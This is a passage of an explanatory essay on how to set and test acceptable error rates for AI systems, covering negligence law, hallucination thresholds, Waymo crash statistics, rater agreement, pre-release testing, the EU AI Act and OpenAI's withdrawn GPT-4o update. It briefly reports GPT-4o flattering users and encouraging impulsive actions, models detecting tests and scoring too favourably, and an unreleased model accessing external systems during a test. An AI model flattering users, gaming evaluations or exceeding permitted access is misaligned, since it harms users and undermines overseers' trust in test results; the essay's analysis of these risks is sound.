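One objection to relying on industry practice is that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one. An American court held the owners liable anyway, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. Fraser sees a similar danger in AI law. If a company can satisfy its duty by matching the "state of the art", the largest developers help to set their own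 standard through their practice.

Which general-purpose AI model is best also depends on the measure. A regulator that used the guessing measure described earlier would make Gemini 4 Argon the standard, but one that counted correct answers would choose Claude Fable 5.2.

### Benefits greater than costs

Under a plain cost-benefit rule, a precaution is required only if it prevents more harm than it costs. Judge Learned Hand, who also decided the tug case, gave the rule its best-known legal form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if

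B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw on negligence law of this kind. For the retailer, B is €3,000 and the harm prevented is €2,400, so it may leave out the employee check that the British rule would require.

The argument for this rule is that money spent on a poor precaution can't be spent on a better one. But the rule adds together everyone's gains and losses, which may fall on different people. The retailer keeps the €3,000, while the wrongful refusals harm customers. If most of those customers write poor English, the system can be unfair even though the total is favourable.

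The same reasoning can produce a threshold for a single answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

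p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling the pt term on both sides leaves p > t.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is t = L/(1 + L). An office worker who saves five minutes with a good draft and loses half a minute on a useless one has L = 0.1, so a draft is worth requesting if it has more than a 9 per cent chance of being good. When L is 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. If a wrong answer about ibuprofen is 999 times as bad as a right one is good, it is 99.9 per cent. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

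This formula assumes that declining to answer does no harm. If declining does harm c, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(L + 1). With L = 9 and c = 2, it is 70 per cent instead of 90. A chatbot that declines does little harm to a patient who can phone a pharmacist, but it may do a good deal to one who can't reach anybody, so the same model could reasonably answer the second patient when it is less confident.

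Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests, not as a complete account of acceptable risk. They consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that inventing a meaning for an acronym is less serious than making a mistake about how much weight a lift can carry. They also point out that scoring +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one makes guessing worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a threshold that doesn't suit every use. Anyone who adopts such a benchmark also adopts, knowingly or not, its weighting of wrong answers against right ones.

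The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, and following it can make a model look worse. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline whenever their two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so they would have dropped in an accuracy ranking.

### What the exposed people accept

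In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour. He compared the risk of death per hour from activities such as flying and hunting with their estimated benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them, and tolerate more risk when the benefit is greater. This approach is appealing because it relies on what people do rather than what experts think they should do.

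However, people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered many current risks too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing levels show what society accepts. They were still willing to accept more risk in return for more benefit.

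The sample was small and hardly representative, and people's answers to such questions can change with the wording. But the study shows why a system's popularity is weak evidence that people consent to its risks. The patient chose to ask a chatbot about ibuprofen, so Starr would count her risk as voluntary. If nobody has told her how often it gives dangerous answers, though, her choice shows very little about the error rate she would accept. The refund customer's use of a system shows even less, because that customer did not choose it.

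### At least as good as the human replaced

A new system can be judged against the people it replaces because, if it does less harm than they do, refusing it on safety grounds leaves the public worse off. Driverless cars provide the most detailed example. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, compared its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance.

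To make that comparison, Waymo had to count the same kinds of events for both groups. Driverless car companies have had to report even minor contact, whereas people often don't report crashes to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. This correction increases the reduction Waymo can claim, but the reduction would still be 74 per cent without it, assuming Waymo divided a reported human rate of about 2.56 by 0.68.

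A comparison between Waymo and human drivers also has to use the same unit for both. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it has to compare its rate with the 3.3 figure. Using the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

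Location makes an even bigger difference. The human rate was 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A hypothetical car with a rate of 2.5 everywhere would have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but more in Phoenix. Waymo excludes freeways and weights the human figures by the areas where its cars drive. It can't yet adjust for the time of day because it lacks the data on human driving.

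The average driver is also a debatable benchmark, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of newer cars, a stricter comparison. The company would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

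Rare events require much more data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, a company paper from 2020, concluded that 6.1 million miles was too little to judge severe crashes. Even with no severe crashes, that distance could only have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below about 0.5 per million miles. The company now puts the human rate for crashes with a serious injury or death at 0.21 per million miles. After 271.3 million miles, it can show a 95 per cent reduction in those crashes but still can't draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

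IIHS, an outside research institute funded by American insurers, confirmed the general result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Austin their overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

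A good result for one company doesn't carry over to another. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two companies' cars with human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers did, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

Critics think the human standard is too low. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it better than nothing but "an unlivable standard". If human drivers kill too many people, matching them perpetuates a risk that better roads or lower speeds could reduce. This objection is stronger against treating the human rate as the final goal than against using it as a minimum. Before each release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough by making a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. This is separate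 from its comparison with human drivers, which Waymo doesn't treat as proof of adequate safety.

Most uses of general-purpose AI have no equivalent of police reports and mileage. The woman who asks an assistant about help with her rent might otherwise ask a charity's adviser, search the web or get no advice at all. Each alternative gives a different baseline, and probably nobody knows the error rate of any of them. The charity could find out its advisers' error rate by giving the same 500 settled cases to them and to the assistant, then having experts mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The result would be a baseline for only one kind of question in one place.

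### One system, several verdicts

The table applies each rule to the refund system's 2 per cent error rate. All the facts are invented.

| Rule | What the retailer also knows | Is 2 per cent acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Company policy allows 1 per cent | No |
| As low as reasonably practicable | An employee check costs €3,000 and prevents €2,400 of harm | Not until the retailer adds the check |
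| Best available technique | A rival product at a similar price gets 1.2 per cent wrong | No |
| Benefits greater than costs | The same check costs more than it saves | Yes |
| At least as good as people | The retailer's staff get 3 per cent wrong | Yes |
| What exposed people accept | Nobody has asked the customers | Unknown |

More testing would not resolve these disagreements, because the rules rest on different views of what the retailer owes its customers. But the retailer could combine the rules by treating its staff's 3 per cent as a maximum and still adding any check whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This resembles the British approach and avoids the worst results of using either rule alone.

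### How much evidence a threshold needs

Once someone has chosen a level, testers have to show that the system meets it. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is p, and a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

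(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if there is one failure. The choice of 95 per cent is itself a judgement about how much evidence is enough, and 99 per cent confidence requires about 4,600 failure-free trials.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in a billion, testers need about 3 billion trials. If each trial is an hour of flight, 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take over 340 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing therefore can't establish such rates for flight software. A popular chatbot could produce 3 billion answers much sooner, but somebody would have to check them all.

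The calculation also assumes that the trials represent actual use, are independent of one another, and all have the same chance of failure. These assumptions are reasonable for a valve that engineers test repeatedly under realistic conditions, but they usually don't hold for open-ended AI.

Test questions tend to resemble one another. Suppose testers write 30 questions about medicines and reword each one 100 times. They have 3,000 trials, but a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely as well. If results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, a standard approximation gives an effective sample of

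3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

A clean run would then support a claim of "below 5 per cent", not "below 0.1 per cent".

Failures in real use also cluster. If a wording that always triggers a refund spreads online, one weakness can cause thousands of failures in a day. The evidence weakens further when the model is updated or when users ask questions that no tester thought of.

A second model can check the first, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers, the pair misses 1 in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with 27 versions of a program written separately by different programmers. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Models trained on much of the same text may well have the same problem.

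Testers can allow for some of this by adding a safety margin, so that a system must score better than the threshold to pass. If the retailer's limit is 2 per cent and it tests 2,000 complaints, it needs a measured error rate of about 1.5 per cent or less to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit. That margin covers only chance variation in the sample. Narrowing the range of uses would help the retailer more than a larger margin, because it would make the test cases more like the real ones.

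### Whether the measure is sound enough

All these calculations assume that someone can recognise a failure. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, with the three psychiatrists whose low agreement *Measurement Without Validity* cites. The psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on eight factors such as correctness, empathy and potential harm. They used the same five-point scales, after practising together for 90 minutes.

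An overall intraclass correlation of 0.269 means only about 27 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. The rest came from the raters and measurement error. The raters disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could be most serious.

Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. The first psychiatrist's scores averaged 2.1 and the second's 3.8, so a model that needed an average of 3 would pass only with the second.

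Low agreement coefficients can exaggerate disagreement when the answers barely differ in quality. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports negative coefficients for some of the models on which its raters agreed most, because those models hardly changed from day to day. But that can't explain the 163 cases in which two experts applied different standards to the same text.

*Measurement Without Validity* attributes such results to a loose definition. Jafari and colleagues instead think the psychiatrists have different but defensible views of good care, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds. Both explanations fit the dispute over limits. If the scale had asked whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, the psychiatrists would almost certainly have agreed. But someone would first have had to decide that a good answer must include that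 statement.

Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four raters judged how far a model had recognised a user's worsening delusions. Their agreement was 0.761 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That would meet the 0.70 minimum that *Measurement Without Validity* proposes for safety scores, but not the 0.80 it proposes for decisions about deployment.

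AI judges can also do fairly well with specific criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used seven, such as whether an answer validates a delusion. Three AI judges agreed with the human consensus at 0.56 to 0.75 on a similar scale, Cohen's κ. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1, so a judge can apply one criterion badly and still have an acceptable average.

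Raters can agree by chance, so a simple percentage of agreement can't replace these coefficients. Two raters who each mark 95 per cent of answers "safe" at random will agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It chose those papers to illustrate different problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

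Automatic marking removes disagreement between markers, but it can still be wrong. If the question is what the capital of France is, a program that looks for the word "Paris" will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". In the original version of the airline test described earlier, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. Simulated customers also introduce errors. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. When results can vary that much, there is no point arguing over whether the threshold should be 95 or 96 per cent.

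Marking errors are especially damaging when the threshold is strict. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers is dangerous, and a marker catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. The marker will flag about 1.1 per cent of all answers, roughly eleven times the true rate. Experts could recheck the flagged answers, but that would not find the dangerous ones the marker missed. If a marker misses half of all dangerous answers, 3,000 trials with no dangerous answers found show only that the true rate is below 1 in 500.

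## Whether the levels must be reached before wide deployment

The retailer can keep its refund system away from customers until tests on old complaints show that it meets the chosen limit. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can't test everything people will ask. It could release the chatbot anyway, watch for errors and correct them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do before the company corrects them, and on whether it can still correct them.

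### The case for testing first

Someone who wants the levels met before release can argue as follows:

1. Every user of a model is exposed to the same faults, so one fault does harm wherever people use it.
2. Some harms can't be undone, and neither can some releases.
3. Withdrawing a system becomes costly once people depend on it.
4. So a provider should show that a model meets the acceptable levels before releasing it widely.

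Suppose a chatbot makes one serious error in every 100,000 answers. At a billion answers a day, it makes 10,000 serious errors daily. Pharmacists answering as many questions with the same error rate would make as many errors, but they would not keep repeating the same ones. But the provider can correct a model for all its users at once, which nobody can do with pharmacists. The first premise therefore matters most when errors cause harm quickly or take a long time to correct.

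The second premise covers the patient who takes a dangerous combination of tablets today, because a correction next week will not help her. It also covers developers who publish a model's weights, because they can remove the file from their website but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. One advantage of downloading is that a deployer can keep using the exact version it tested. But a fault discovered later remains in every copy that its owner doesn't replace.

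On the third premise, suppose a retailer automates refunds and then closes its complaints department. If it finds a fault in the system six months later, it has nobody to take the work back. A test before launch would have delayed the automation by a few weeks, while the retailer still had the staff.

### The case against

Many failures appear only in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a new model had exposed failures the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had written new tests and strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in learning from release, but here it admitted a weakness in its own tests.

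Before releasing a model, developers can get some of the evidence that would otherwise come from its use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They then count the faults in the replacements. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made similar retrospective forecasts for other models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. A few errors were roughly ten times larger.

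The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion answers a day, a fault just under that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times a day. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask a more capable model, and the method replays a single answer, not months of use. The method therefore weakens the objection for common faults, but not for rare faults or faults that develop slowly.

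Delaying a release can also cause harm. Suppose a chatbot now gives 30 dangerous answers per million health questions, its replacement would give 20, and the required maximum is 10. If people ask a million health questions a day, holding the replacement back for 90 days leads to 900 more dangerous answers than releasing it. A regulator should therefore compare a new model with whatever people will use in the meantime, as well as with the required level.

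A third objection is that fixed levels go out of date. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. With such a procedure in place, outdated levels are a reason to revise the levels rather than to release systems before reaching them.

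Finally, developers can train for a known test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 almost always classified material from some traditional tests as a test, but did so for only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will be too favourable. Testing with replayed conversations helps avoid this, as does generating new tasks for each test, which Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

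### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Bommasani and colleagues give the early internet as an example of technical choices that persisted even as risks emerged.

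They also discuss an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international review of AI safety. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait may be unprepared if capabilities suddenly improve. A later report on California's policy, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. Rules, like the technology Collingridge worried about, can become hard to change.

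Both reports recommend rules that generate evidence, such as duties to disclose test results and report incidents, and California's SB 53 follows this approach. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that governments need not wait for observed harm, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

The evidence dilemma is less severe for reliability than for some other AI risks. Bommasani and colleagues list reliability problems among the risks with clear evidence of harm, and put large-scale job losses and loss of control of AI among those with less certain evidence. A provider can also gather much of the evidence itself by asking a model thousands of questions before release. But it can't learn from such tests whether patients will stop phoning a pharmacist after a year of using a chatbot, so Collingridge's problem remains for effects of that kind.

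### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release can pass its tests and still go wrong, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

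The company's checks before release went as follows.

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | No failure reported; they dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
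| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public account, appeared on 29 April. It attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The fuller account followed on 2 May. Since both accounts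 are OpenAI's own, outsiders can't judge how strong the testers' warning was.

A higher pass mark on the existing tests would not have stopped the update, because none of them measured sycophancy. It was possible to find the fault before release, since some testers had noticed that something was wrong. The trial with users missed it because the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people can like a model that agrees with them.

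OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. Before that, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

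### What OpenAI requires before release now

The promise didn't specify how unreliable a model would have to be for OpenAI to block it. OpenAI's published release criteria are more specific about severe harms. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also announced the Frontier Governance Framework, to match new legal requirements. The announcement lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not everyday reliability.

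At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that can block a model even from internal use. Many of the other results compare Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The overview gives no maximum rate of wrong answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, similarly focuses on containment, alignment, monitoring and misuse.

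OpenAI also publishes hallucination rates on a web page. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reports that the company uses this page as "one part" of its decisions about deployment. OpenAI may also have internal minimums, but a patient can't find out from these documents what rate of wrong answers would stop a release. Improvement over the previous model is useful evidence, but an improved model can still be too unreliable for questions about medicines.

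### Whether an update needs a fresh test

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that a provider must test the finished update, because tests of the separate changes had shown nothing wrong. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A provider can easily rerun its automated tests for each update, but in this case the automated results looked good, so experienced testers also need to use each update, and the provider has to take their doubts seriously.

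Changes to the system prompt need testing too. OpenAI reduced much of the sycophancy by changing only that prompt, so a careless change could presumably do as much harm. Even an unchanged model needs occasional retesting because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, companies move databases and update the tools that agents use.

A deployer such as the retailer also has to repeat its own test before switching to a new version. It can do so only if the provider announces the update and keeps the old version available for long enough.

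### Staged release

Releasing a model to a few users first, and to more once it has done well, limits the harm from faults that tests miss. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* reported that OpenAI would first give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days.

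The first stage has to be large enough for faults to appear and for somebody to notice them. An error that occurs once in 100,000 answers has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300,000. If only one in 50 people who receive such an answer reports it, the provider needs about 15 million answers for the same chance of receiving at least one report. It can use fewer if it checks a sample itself instead of waiting for complaints.

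The first users also have to resemble the later ones. Business partners may never ask about ibuprofen, so their experience would be weak evidence of how the model would work for patients. A few days is enough to notice that a model flatters everyone, but not to find out whether people become too dependent on it. The provider also needs to decide in advance which results would stop the next stage, because otherwise staging the release only delays the launch.

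### Levels that depend on use and autonomy

A provider or deployer can also allow a model for some uses before others. A company might offer it for drafting emails now and for advice on medicines only after testing it on such questions. Low-risk uses then do not have to wait for high-risk ones. However, the company must be able to restrict the model to the permitted uses, which is easy in a refund system but hard in a chatbot that accepts any question. The chatbot could refer questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist until testing is complete, but somebody would have to test how reliably it recognises those questions.

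Rabanser and colleagues want the required level of reliability to rise with an agent's autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. They note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code. An organisation could demand minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated trial to real work.

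The effect of review is simple to calculate. If an agent gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches a share d of those errors, the share that reaches customers is

e × (1 − d)

Suppose the retailer will accept wrong decisions for 1 per cent of customers. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the agent's errors, the agent can be wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the reviewer catches half, the limit is 2 per cent, and with no reviewer it is 1 per cent. This assumes that reviewers don't change correct decisions to wrong ones.

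The retailer therefore has to measure d as well as e, for instance by planting known errors in the work the reviewer checks. It should repeat the measurement because people may check less carefully as an agent improves. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters given the more accurate AI checked less carefully. If a reviewer trusts an agent too easily, the agent may need to meet almost the same standard as one that works alone.

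### Monitoring with a duty to withdraw

A provider could instead release a system on condition that it monitors the results and withdraws the system if they are bad enough. The retailer might check 300 decisions a week and hand refund decisions back to its staff if it finds 12 or more errors. At an acceptable error rate of 2 per cent, that rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the retailer would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting it in any one week.

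The trigger for withdrawal should be fixed in advance, because withdrawal costs the provider money, which gives it a reason to explain bad results away. The provider also needs a working replacement, which in OpenAI's case was the previous version of GPT-4o. Incident reports from users and deployers can reveal harms that the provider's checks miss. Bommasani and colleagues favour such reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, and because existing regulators could often act on the reports.

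Monitoring doesn't help people harmed before a system is withdrawn. About five days passed between the start of the GPT-4o rollout and the end of the rollback. In that time, the chatbot with 10,000 serious errors a day would make 50,000. That may be tolerable if the errors are bad restaurant tips, but not if they are dangerous doses. Providers should therefore have to meet a level before wide release for serious and irreversible harms that testers already know how to measure. Monitoring is reasonable for minor faults and for those that no test could have been expected to find.

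A duty to withdraw a model is almost useless if its weights can be downloaded. A developer that wants evidence from real use could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months and publish the weights only if the results are good.

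## What the law requires and what it leaves to standards bodies

So far the retailer and the chatbot company have chosen their own levels. The European Union's AI Act limits that choice for systems it classes as high-risk, whose providers will have to meet legal requirements on risk, accuracy and transparency. But the Act expresses these requirements in words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", and somebody else has to decide what those words mean for a particular product.

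### When the high-risk rules reach a general-purpose model

The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use, either in a product that already needs outside safety checks under EU law, such as certain medical devices, or for a purpose listed in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the Annex III fields as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

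The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to a general-purpose model only when somebody builds it into a system for a high-risk use. If a recruitment firm buys access to a language model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is then responsible for the whole system, including the behaviour of a model it did not train. Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it takes a general chatbot already on the market and gives it the new purpose of ranking applicants. The model's developer normally has to give such companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations (Article 53), but it doesn't have to ensure that the model ranks applicants well.

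Many everyday uses fall outside these rules. Annex III does not include refunds, so the retailer's system isn't high-risk whatever its error rate. A general chatbot that answers the patient's question about ibuprofen isn't high-risk either, unless its provider intends it for a medical use that makes it a regulated medical device. An assistant would be high-risk if a public authority used it to decide whether the woman qualifies for help with her rent, but the high-risk rules would probably not apply if she asked a general assistant the same question at home.

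### Four requirements without a number

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider reduces risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable" | How much risk, and in whose judgement |
| 13 | The system is transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately | How well a deployer has to understand it |
| 15 | The system achieves an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and performs consistently throughout its life | Which measure, and what score |
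| 86 | The deployer gives an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" | How much detail |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a threshold. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose and that they have defined in advance. The recruitment firm must therefore write down a number, such as the largest share of qualified applicants the tool may wrongly reject, but it chooses the number itself.

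Article 15 also requires the provider to declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. An employer could compare two tools if both providers used the same measure. But if one declares 85 per cent accuracy, the employer still doesn't know whether that is "appropriate" for ranking applicants. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which would help employers compare tools but not decide what level of accuracy is appropriate.

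Under Article 13, the instructions supplied to the employer must describe, where applicable, any features of the hiring tool that help explain its output. Article 86 lets the applicant ask the employer what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. It covers most Annex III uses, and it applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She might learn that the tool placed her 240th out of 300 and that the recruiter read only the first 50 applications. The wording is less clear on whether she could also find out why the tool placed her 240th.

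For most Annex III uses, the provider also checks its own compliance before sale, without an outside inspector. National authorities can challenge its judgement later, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Courts can review the authorities' decisions. The provider, which has a commercial interest in selling the product, is therefore usually the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to narrow that discretion.

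### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU legislators have often put only the "essential requirements" for a product into law and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in February 2026:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025, after the Act had become law.
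2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text.
3. The public can comment through the national bodies. For the draft on risk management, ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Greek body, gives a comment period from 7 May to 30 June 2026.
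4. The members of CEN and CENELEC vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies its request and the law.
6. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The law firm CMS stresses that this presumption is rebuttable. If the recruitment firm follows a listed standard, an authority can still investigate its tool but has to show what is wrong. A firm that doesn't follow the standard can comply in some other way, but has to produce its own evidence that its method is good enough. Before listing, a standard is voluntary guidance and doesn't create this presumption.

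The Commission has limited power over the content of standards. It can refuse to list a standard that falls short of the law. After listing, a member state or the European Parliament can object, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the listing. But the Commission considers that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a draft that satisfies the law. When standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows it to write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity. In February it was not planning any, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

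### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The standards are late. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*, public comment on the draft about logging (automatically recording what a system does) began on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the deadline of 12 February 2025.

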